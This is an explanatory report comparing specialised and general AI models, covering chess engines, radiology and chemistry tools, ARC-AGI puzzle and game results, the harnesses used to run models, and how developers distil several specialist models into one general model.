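A chess program can play millions of games against itself, each with a definite result. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, combines a search through possible moves with a small neural network that evaluates positions. It runs on an ordinary computer and is far stronger than any human.

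In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could learn to play chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion training examples. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rated every legal move and chose the one with the highest rating.

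The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. In a tournament among programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, limited to 0.05 seconds for each move it considered, was rated 2706. By the Elo formula, that 407-point gap means Stockfish should take about 91 percent of the available points. The model received only the current position, so it could not tell when repeating moves would turn a winning game into a draw.

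The model was distilled from a specialist. Like AlphaZero's chess network, it has a general-purpose design but was trained only on chess, so its success is not evidence for broad training.

General language models have done much worse. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a rating of 1755 against other programs, respectable for a model that learned chess only from text. Newer models did not reliably improve on this. o3 won a tournament for general models held by Google's Kaggle platform in August 2025, but the former world champion Magnus Carlsen put its level at about 1200, that of a casual club player.

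An opinion piece published by O'Reilly in August 2026 describes ChatGPT and its competitors making illegal moves within a few turns, and attributes this to how little of their training concerned chess. The piece includes no measurements of the newest models, whose chess may have improved along with their mathematics. A few lines of code can reject illegal moves, but choosing a good legal move is much harder.

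### Specialised models as tools

A general model that can run software doesn't need to play chess well, because it can start Stockfish and report the engine's move. This also works for less exact tasks.

In an early example from radiology, *General-Purpose vs. Domain-Adapted Large Language Models for Extraction of Structured Data* (Dhanaliwala, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) compared two systems that turn written chest X-ray reports into database entries. One used RadLing, a model with 335 million parameters trained on a million radiology reports. The other used GPT-4 with similar solved examples in its prompt. On 499 reports with 44 entries each, RadLing's system achieved an F1 score of 97 and GPT-4's achieved 78. GPT-4 had particular trouble distinguishing a finding that the radiologist had ruled out from one that the report didn't mention.

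The team then used RadLing to choose the examples for GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4's score rose to 92, compared with 36 without any examples. RadLing had learned which radiology sentences have similar meanings, so it could find more useful examples than OpenAI's general embedding model. Most of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, the company behind RadLing, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Still, the experiment shows that a small specialised model can improve a general one even when the specialised model handles only one step.

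ChemCrow, described by Bran, Cox and colleagues in 2023, applied the approach to chemistry by giving GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including ones that predict reactions and plan how to make a molecule. Chemists rated its answers above those of GPT-4 alone, especially on harder tasks. When GPT-4 graded the answers, it rated its own unaided ones higher, though they were fluent but often wrong, so specialist tools can improve a general model's answers even when the model scores them lower.

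For a known task, the best system may then be a general model paired with a specialist, which has to remain better only at its own step. Unfamiliar tasks depend mostly on the general model, which has to decide whether any tool applies and notice when the tool's output makes no sense. OpenAI's protein work used this arrangement. If most specialised models ended up as tools, that would not count against them, but fewer people would use them directly.

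### Does the simulator explanation hold?

If this explanation is right, specialised systems should keep their advantage longest where the data are not language and a fast, exact simulator or checker is available. The table compares this prediction with the evidence so far.

| Task | Mostly language? | Fast, exact simulator or checker? | Position of specialised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | Yes | Far ahead |
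| Protein design | No | No | Still needed, now alongside general models |
| Questions about medical images | Partly | No | Ahead until developers tune the general model |
| Predictions from hospital notes | Yes | No | Ahead |
| Public financial text | Yes | No | Behind on most tasks |
| Contest mathematics and programming | Yes | Yes | Level with general models or behind them |

Chess and finance fit the prediction well, but chess is the only task in the table that meets both conditions, so the support comes almost entirely from board games. General models caught up with specialists on medical images after light tuning, which suggests that unusual data alone gives a specialist only a temporary lead. In mathematics and programming, an exact checker can help general models just as much, because their developers can also use it for reinforcement learning.

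Hospital notes are the clearest exception. They are language, and no simulator can produce new patients with known outcomes, yet Lang1 beat much larger general models at predicting events such as readmission. A better explanation is that specialised models keep their advantage where their developers have relevant training data that developers of general models lack or haven't used. Chess engines can generate such data, and hospitals collect it as they treat patients. This explanation also fits the financial results, since most of Bloomberg's training text was of a kind that others could obtain. However, companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom test the explanation.

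Chess would be a good test of the two explanations. A developer could add billions of positions labelled by Stockfish to a general model's training, as Ruoss and colleagues did for their specialised one. If the general model then played at grandmaster level and kept its other abilities, the present gap would mostly reflect a lack of interest in teaching it chess. Stockfish would probably still win, because it also searches. Adding hospital records to a general model's training would be much harder. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* warns that a model can reveal private details from the notes it trained on, so a hospital puts its patients' privacy at risk if it shares either its records or a model trained on them.

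## Small purpose-built systems and large models on novel puzzles

Most of the tasks compared so far resemble something a developer could train a model on in advance. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that each have their own rule, which is meant to remove the advantage of such training. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs it along with two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Networks thousands of times smaller than those behind chatbots have done surprisingly well on the first two tests, which raises the question of whether reasoning needs scale at all.

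### How the puzzles work

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after the same hidden change, and the solver must apply that change to a new grid. Here is a small invented example. Models receive the grids as numbers, and in this one 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green and 2 is red.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
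Before   After       Before   After       Before   After
0 0 3    0 0 0       0 3 3    0 2 0       3 3 0      ?
3 0 0    0 0 2       0 3 0    0 2 3       0 0 0
0 0 3    3 0 2       0 3 3    0 2 3       3 0 3
```

In both examples the green cells drop to the bottom of their columns and one column turns red. The simplest rule that fits both is that the tallest column turns red. The first example would also fit the rule that any column with two cells turns red, but in the second a column with two cells stays green while the one with three turns red. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 0 0, 2 0 0 and 2 3 3.

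The puzzles need only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. A typical attempt takes a person 2.3 minutes, according to *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026). ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, left out puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules, as the example does. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average person's accuracy at 76 percent on the first test and 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

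Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions don't help, and a handful of examples is far too few for ordinary training. The Foundation also keeps most of the test puzzles secret. The guide *Navigating ARC-AGI* lists about 1,000 public training puzzles and three test sets of 120 each: one public, one semi-private and one private. The semi-private set is for testing commercial and open models, and the private set decides the yearly competition, where entries run without internet access. Scores from different sets are only roughly comparable.

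Although each ARC puzzle has a new rule, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that they all share a very specific structure. Each has one correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule that fits, and provides all the information the solver needs. A system could therefore become very good at finding new rules in coloured grids without being able to reason about anything else.

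### Two kinds of progress, and a reset

General models did badly at first. GPT-3 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called this a surprising step up in ability but noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

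Purpose-built systems were improving at the same time. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) trace recent progress on ARC-AGI-1 to heavy computation with frontier models and to training specifically for the benchmark. By 2025 the two approaches had reached similar scores. ARC-AGI-2 then appeared, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports the following percentage scores on the semi-private sets.

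| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 at medium effort (general model) | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| ARChitects (built for the 2024 competition) | 56.0 | 2.5 |
| Icecuber (built for the 2020 competition) | 17.0 | 1.6 |

The Foundation generally treats scores below 5 percent on the new test as noise, so all three systems essentially failed. If o3 had learned to reason about unfamiliar problems in general, its score should have fallen less on harder puzzles in the same format. The same is true of the ARChitects system, so the low scores on the new test don't favour either route.

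### The Tiny Recursive Model

The most striking small system came later in 2025. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a network with about 7 million parameters, while even a small chatbot has billions. ARC Prize (2025), reviewing that year's competition, describes how it improves a draft answer in a loop:

1. The software turns the puzzle into lists of numbers, x. The network starts with a draft answer, y, and a hidden state, z, which serves as its working memory.
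2. The network updates z several times, each time using x, y and the current z.
3. It updates the draft y, using the new z.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 16 times, and the last draft is its answer.

In the example puzzle, an early draft might put every cell in the right place but leave them all green, and a later pass could turn the tallest column red. Because every pass reuses the same few weights, the network can carry out a long computation without being large. TRM scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The second score is low but higher than o3's 3 percent, which was measured on a different set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

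TRM simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has two linked modules that work at different speeds. HRM's developers credited much of its success to this hierarchy. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis published by ARC Prize in August 2025, found that replacing the hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. The outer loop, which feeds each answer back for another round of improvement, improved performance substantially. Most of the performance also came from training on the example pairs of the test puzzles themselves, and relatively little from training on other puzzles.

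*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the pseudonymous researcher mvakde, describes training a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1's public test set and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM, without any recursion. This is good evidence that such scores don't require recursion, although recursion might still help a network that already has the other improvements.

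Two features of the transformer mattered far more. The first encodes each cell's position in the grid, whereas ordinary language models treat text as a single line. Removing this encoding lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24 percent. The second is a list of learned numbers for each puzzle, which identifies which puzzle's rule to apply. Removing this list also lowered the score to 24 percent. Training a separate network on each puzzle gave 20 percent, so learning from many puzzles together helped here.

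TRM's reputation for being tiny also depends on leaving out its lists for individual puzzles. According to mvakde, the figure of 7 million parameters excludes more than 100 million embedding weights that TRM also trains, which make it partly a lookup table. TRM is still small next to a chatbot, but a comparison by parameter count should include these weights.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, learns nothing before the test, so transfer from other data cannot explain its results. It starts with 76,000 random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time, for about 20 minutes each, searching for the shortest description of the examples. It solved about 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers did build knowledge of grids into the network's structure, and that knowledge is of little use for a question in words.

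### Training on the test puzzle

All these networks rely on test-time training, as AlphaProof did. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater*, argue for using it to make larger neural networks work on ARC too. A typical procedure has these steps:

1. Take the puzzle's example pairs, whose answers are known.
2. Make variations by rotating or reflecting every grid, or by swapping colours in all of them.
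3. Train the model briefly to produce the "after" grids in these variations.
4. Give the updated model several versions of the test grid, undo the rotations and colour swaps in its answers, and choose the answer that appears most consistently.

A grid has eight orientations, and the nine colours other than black can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so each puzzle has up to 2.9 million versions. Turning the example puzzle on its side makes its cells slide sideways instead of falling, but the pairs still follow one consistent rule. The procedure can make many training examples from two or three because people know that colour and orientation rarely matter to this kind of rule. There is no equally simple way to make correct variations of a legal question or a program.

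Test-time training gives a model no practice on other rules, so competitors also create synthetic puzzles to train on. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget won the 2025 competition with NVARC. They trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles, trained it again on each test puzzle, and added components based on TRM. The system scored 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private set at $0.20 a puzzle.

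Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model the Foundation had verified by then, scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81, and a harness from the company Poetiq, which had the model repeatedly generate and revise solutions, raised this to 54 percent at about $31. General models were therefore more accurate, but the specialised system cost a small fraction as much to run. None of these prices includes the earlier training, whereas mvakde's 67 cents covers both training the network from scratch and running it on every puzzle.

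### The 2026 competition

A year later the accuracy gap between competition entries and commercial models had nearly closed. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent on the private set, and three other teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results and a score of 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent.

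At least one leading competition entry that runs offline on modest hardware uses a large, existing general model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard using Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis divides these into a main model of 125 billion, of which 6 billion are active for each token, and a lookup table of 51 billion.

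In Frieder's system, several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle. Each writes programs to reproduce the hidden change and tests them on the examples, and another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The agents run on OpenAI's ordinary Codex software. Much of the specialised effort went into fitting the model on four small processors by removing some of its parts and storing the rest at three bits per weight. One of the selected entries also used weights trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together, not to any single component.

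The table collects the main scores on ARC-AGI-2, as percentages. They come from different test sets, so small differences mean little.

| System | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million, plus embeddings | 8 |
| NVARC (2025) | about 4 billion | 24.03 |
| Model trained from scratch (2026) | 76 million | 35.69 |
| Frieder's system (2026) | 176 billion | 87.22 |
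| GPT-6.2 (2026) | undisclosed | 95.8 |

The 76-million-parameter model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the previous year's winner but scored higher, so better methods can substitute for a good deal of scale. It still scored more than 50 points below the entry built on a large general model. Press reports of Chen's winning score don't provide evidence for either small purpose-built systems or large general models, because neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the model Chen used.

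Case and Danger's AlexNot uses hand-written rules and no neural network. It searches for short programs that fit a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public set in about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard, above NVARC's 24.03 percent the year before, which suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles.

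### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed format of examples and answers with short video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The system gets no description of the rules, the controls or the goal, and has to discover them by acting. This partly answers the earlier objection that ARC puzzles never require exploration.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. An average person would score much lower, because the baseline excludes anyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48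 percent on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1 percent, the news site The Decoder reported. Some models that do well on ARC-AGI-2 still score poorly on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 the Foundation's results page listed Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar ARC-AGI-2 score, 83.9 percent, but scored 72.44 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Skill with static grids evidently does not guarantee skill with interactive games, despite the general factor across ordinary benchmarks.

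### What the harness adds

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the semi-private games, depending on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets too long. The table shows percentages at four of the six reasoning settings.

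| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, going from no reasoning to the maximum added only about 2 points, while changing the harness added between 36 and 81 points, depending on the setting. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, because the model did not have to work out the game again from its notes.

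OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about the last 42 grids. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much output.

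Other teams raised the same model's score on the same games much further without changing its weights. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 percent with a harness in which the model writes code and must state a prediction with each batch of moves, which tests its understanding of the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and plan inside it. They scored 95.35 percent, but they reran the weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. The same model therefore had published scores of 13, 38, 85 and 95 percent.

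The largest of these figures may not carry over to hidden games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that its tools may have adapted indirectly to the public games and that only testing on the private set can show whether they did. This is less of a concern for GPT-6 Astra's scores, which come from games that OpenAI had not seen.

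A single ARC-AGI-3 score for a model is therefore misleading. No model could learn a game without software that passes information from one move to the next, so every score measures a model and its harness together. Changing the harness can also change the rankings. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 with 70.3 percent. With the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent, while the Foundation's results page, which seems to list each model's better score, shows Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent.

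The adapter result is still evidence for general models. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so they are not specialised for these games as o1-ioi's hand-built procedure was for one contest. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided that the company reports them and the cost, but concedes that they make comparisons between companies less even. The standard harness is a narrower test of how well a model can decide what it will need to remember.

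Evidence from the competition also favours general harnesses. The top three entries for the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize all ran general open-weight models with 27 to 31 billion parameters (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs, which came first, found that hand-crafted tools made its model perform worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from giving the model the board as an image. The third-placed entry had an elaborate system for proposing and comparing moves, but performed best with it switched off.

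### What the models had already seen

A secret test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. While checking Gemini 3 in 2025, the Foundation found the model reasoning about a grid in phrases such as "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns these colours to the numbers 3 and 6, but the Foundation's prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours. The model must have learned this colour code from ARC material in its training data and recognised the format from bare lists of numbers.

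ARC Prize concluded that the secret and public puzzles had become similar enough for a model to overfit to the format without being trained on any test answers. It could not tell whether developers had trained on such puzzles deliberately, or how much this raised the scores. The evidence concerns one family of models, but public ARC puzzles and their solutions have been online for years, so other models have probably been trained on them too. The online solutions also make a score on the public set weaker evidence of reasoning than a score on the secret set.

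mvakde goes further and argues that large models have learned to solve ARC puzzles and not to reason abstractly. If training on reasoning had produced a general ability, a model that did well on ARC-AGI-1 should have done well on ARC-AGI-2 straight away, and o3 did not. Base models still score in single digits on the second test. On this view the later rise came from after-training, probably with a great deal of synthetic puzzle data. The amount is a guess, since the companies don't publish it, and a harder test can also reset the scores of a system whose ability is general but limited.

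Results on the games are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.6 Sol came out less than four months after ARC-AGI-3 and did very poorly in the official harness, but its score nearly tripled when its reasoning was retained. Practice on these games can't account for that increase, because the weights were the same. GPT-6 Astra later needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. By then OpenAI had had time to train it on similar games, so practice may explain part of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

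### Is scale unnecessary?

The argument that small systems make scale unnecessary rests on how well they perform with little money and data. A network trained for 67 cents on a few thousand example grids matched ARC-AGI-1 scores that general models reached only at the end of 2024, after training on much of the web. This result challenges the view that abstract reasoning appears only in very large networks.

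From 2025 to 2026, the best published score on ARC-AGI-2 for a small network trained from scratch rose from about 8 to 36 percent, while the best for general models rose from about 38 to 96 percent. Nobody has compared the two at equal compute, and the large models probably had far more practice on similar puzzles. A fairer test would train both on the same puzzles and no others like them. The results so far show that moderate success on this format does not require scale, but nobody has reached the top scores with a small system.

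It is largely true that the trained networks solve one kind of puzzle and transfer to nothing else. TRM takes in grids and outputs grids. mvakde's version loses almost half its score without information about the cells' positions, and neither network can handle a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. Neither could attempt an ARC-AGI-3 game without a new design, let alone answer a question about a contract. GPT-6 Astra uses the same weights to play the games and to write software. When another harness let it run code, it wrote separate programs to navigate a maze, fight guards and predict their patrols.

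These methods can be used in more domains than any one network trained with them. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained separate copies of TRM to solve hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to recover known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. Similarly, AlphaZero used separate networks for chess, Go and shogi. In each case, people had to choose the new domain, prepare its data and run the procedure again. Building a new specialist this way is cheap, but none will be ready for a task that nobody has foreseen.

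## General models built from specialists

Some developers now train specialist models that they never release to customers. They make several copies of one model, train each on a different domain, and then train a single general model on what the copies have learned. Much of the general model's reasoning ability therefore comes from specialised training.

### How DeepSeek combined its specialists

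The Chinese company DeepSeek describes this method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a general model from December 2025. The procedure has five steps:

1. The team copies one pretrained base model for each domain. Besides writing and general questions, the domains are mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, software engineering and web search.
2. Each copy goes through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own domain.
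3. The resulting specialists write training examples for their domains, some with long reasoning and others with only a direct answer.
4. The team trains one model on the examples from all the domains.
5. The merged model goes through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, with reasoning, tool use and human preferences mixed together in one stage.

This is a form of distillation, but the teachers are no larger than the student. They are better only because each has had extra training in one domain.

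DeepSeek reports that the merged model was "only marginally below" its specialists before the last step, and that this step effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek gives no scores for the specialists, so outsiders cannot tell which domains lost the most.

A variant called DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale suggests what a narrower model can still gain. Its reinforcement learning used only reasoning problems, including data from DeepSeek's separate mathematics model, and penalised long answers less. Speciale scored 99.2 percent on a February 2025 student mathematics tournament, compared with 92.5 for the general version, and 88.7 against 83.3 on LiveCodeBench. However, it used about 40 percent more tokens per answer on the tournament and 70 percent more on LiveCodeBench, so part of its lead comes from test-time compute.

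DeepSeek had used a simpler version of this method a year earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on answers from expert models in mathematics and coding. This raised its scores in both subjects but made its answers much longer. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni among the later models built from specialists.

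### Teachers that score every token

Xiaomi combined its specialists differently for MiMo-V2-Flash, a general model from late 2025. In the method described in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student answers each problem itself, and a teacher from the same domain scores every token of the answer:

A = ln(T/S)

T is the probability that the teacher gives to the token the student wrote, and S is the student's own probability for it. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. The loss is the average score with its sign reversed:

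L = −average of ln(T/S)

Suppose the student gives "so", "but" and "then" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the next word in a solution, and the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The three words score 0.47, −1.10 and −0.69. The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.23, so the loss is 0.23. It falls to zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. This loss is the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting, now measured from the student to the teacher.

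Unlike GRPO, this method gives each token its own score and needs only one attempt per problem. The student also trains on its own attempts, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes, which a fixed set of perfect solutions would not contain.

Xiaomi published scores for the student and its best teacher on twelve tests. On seven of them, the best teacher was a separate specialist. The student scored slightly higher than the specialist on five of those seven, including AIME 2025 (94.1 percent against 93.9). It scored 0.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 6.3 points lower on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. On the other five tests, no specialist beat the student's own earlier version. The student scored lower than that version on two of these, and the larger drop was 3.9 points in creative writing.

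Developers disagree about whether to also reward the student for correct answers. Xiaomi adds the ordinary reinforcement-learning reward to the teacher's score, so the student can improve on a teacher that is wrong. *Motif 3* (2026) describes switching that reward off. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with twelve specialist teachers, argues that the reward is largely redundant because each teacher has already learned from it. Omitting the reward is reasonable if the teachers are nearly always right in their own domains, but it leaves the student with no way to discover their errors.

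### Specialist teachers in DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

For its next model, DeepSeek adopted token-by-token teaching and dropped the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten teachers, each with a weight w:

L = w1 × KL(student, teacher 1) + w2 × KL(student, teacher 2) + …

DeepSeek calculates each KL divergence over every token the student could have written, whereas Xiaomi scores only the one it did write. In the example above, Xiaomi's method would give a loss of −0.47, 1.10 or 0.69 depending on which word the student wrote, while DeepSeek's would give 0.23 every time. DeepSeek found that including every possible token made training more stable. Some of its specialists differ in how long they reason rather than in subject, so the merged model can answer quickly or after longer reasoning.

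In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept the mixed stage, with reinforcement learning on all domains together, and followed it with distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. The team then trained new specialists from the improved student and repeated the distillation. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Test | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialist teacher | Share of gap closed |
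|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88 |
| BrowseComp (web searches) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17 |

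The student learned the most on tasks that involve using tools and the least on self-contained reasoning. NVIDIA attributes this to the reasoning teacher having trained on a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had not trained on. Token scores can make the student more likely to write one of its usual continuations than another, but they cannot easily teach it something it never writes.

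A related problem is that the teacher's scores are a poor guide when the student's attempts look unlike anything the teacher would write. NVIDIA reduced this mismatch by briefly fine-tuning the student on some of the teachers' data before distillation. On BrowseComp, distillation alone raised the student's score from 31.0 to 33.0, while fine-tuning followed by distillation raised it to 44.4. The same mismatch may explain Xiaomi's weak result on BrowseComp, where the best teacher was the only one in the comparison produced by fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

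The method's results also depend on when training stops. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, while others were still improving.

A specialist can still outperform a well-merged general model on a known task. Ficek and colleagues tuned a contest version of Ultra, starting from a checkpoint that had served as a teacher, and it outscored the released general model on the 2025 informatics olympiad.

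### Averaging weights and mixing domains

Averaging weights takes less computation than any other way of combining specialists, and it requires no further training. The specialists must have the same design and should come from the same base model, or their weights will not correspond. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, training in mathematics raises it to 0.56, and training in coding leaves it unchanged. The average is 0.53, so the merged model keeps half of the mathematical change. If only one of ten specialists had changed the weight, the merged model would keep a tenth of the change.

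Averaging works better than this arithmetic suggests. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging the weights of specialists that handle both images and text closed 67 percent of the gap between the base model and the teachers, before any distillation. It cites two other teams: one found that an equal average of text specialists closed less than half, and the other found that merging recovered most of the gains. The latter team also found that well-tuned training on fixed teacher answers, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, matched the newer method of token-by-token teaching. That method is now popular with developers, but the evidence that it is necessary is mixed.

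The other option is to train one model on all domains at once, without specialists. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) argues that this makes the model less likely to get worse at one domain while improving at another, because every update takes account of every domain. Two months later, NVIDIA found that the benefit weakens as the number of domains grows. Each of Ultra's mixed updates used about 512 problems from some 15 kinds of task. An even split would leave about 34 problems for each kind, which is little to learn from. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes similar trouble balancing domains, which led that team to distil specialists instead.

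*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, compared mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from specialists by training Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters on several mixtures of mathematics problems. Both methods improved the average score on tests close to the training problems. On harder competition problems, both lowered the score below the original model's, by 15.7 points after mixed training and 11.2 after distillation.

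That favours distillation, although the team had not tuned the balance of domains for either method. In an experiment with tiny networks learning artificial arithmetic, however, the distilled networks stopped improving at 80 to 90 percent accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of operations, and mixed reinforcement learning eventually passed them. This is probably because reinforcement learning checks whether answers are correct, while the distilled networks could only imitate imperfect teachers.

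### "Experts" inside a single network

A mixture-of-experts model is one network whose parts train together, unlike DeepSeek's team of specialists. Most of the network's layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a gate selects a few of them for each token, which saves computation.

MiMo-V2-Flash has 47 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 experts in each. Its gates route each token to eight experts per layer, so every token passes through 376 of about 12,000 experts. None of these experts could answer a question alone, and developers don't normally assign them subjects.

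The experts seldom specialise by subject on their own either. In 2024, Mistral AI's researchers found that their Mixtral model used its experts in very similar proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and other scientific articles. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule chooses the experts based only on the token's identity, so the word "cell" goes to the same ones whether the text is about biology or prisons.

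Developers can add some subject specialisation later. *Dynamic Expert Specialization* (2025) describes tuning particular experts in a small DeepSeek model for new domains. But a mixture-of-experts architecture doesn't show whether the developer trained separate mathematics or coding specialists.

### Routers and merged product lines

A router sends each request to one of several complete models. At its release, OpenAI's GPT-5 used a router to choose between a standard model and a dedicated reasoning model. Training one model doesn't interfere with the others, but the router has to estimate what a request needs before any model has worked on it.

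Suppose two specialists each answer 80 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 50 percent in the other's. A router that picks the right specialist nine times in ten gives an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 percent. A merged model would beat this if it scored less than 3 points below each specialist in that specialist's own field. It could also handle a request that needs both kinds of skill, which a router must send to only one specialist.

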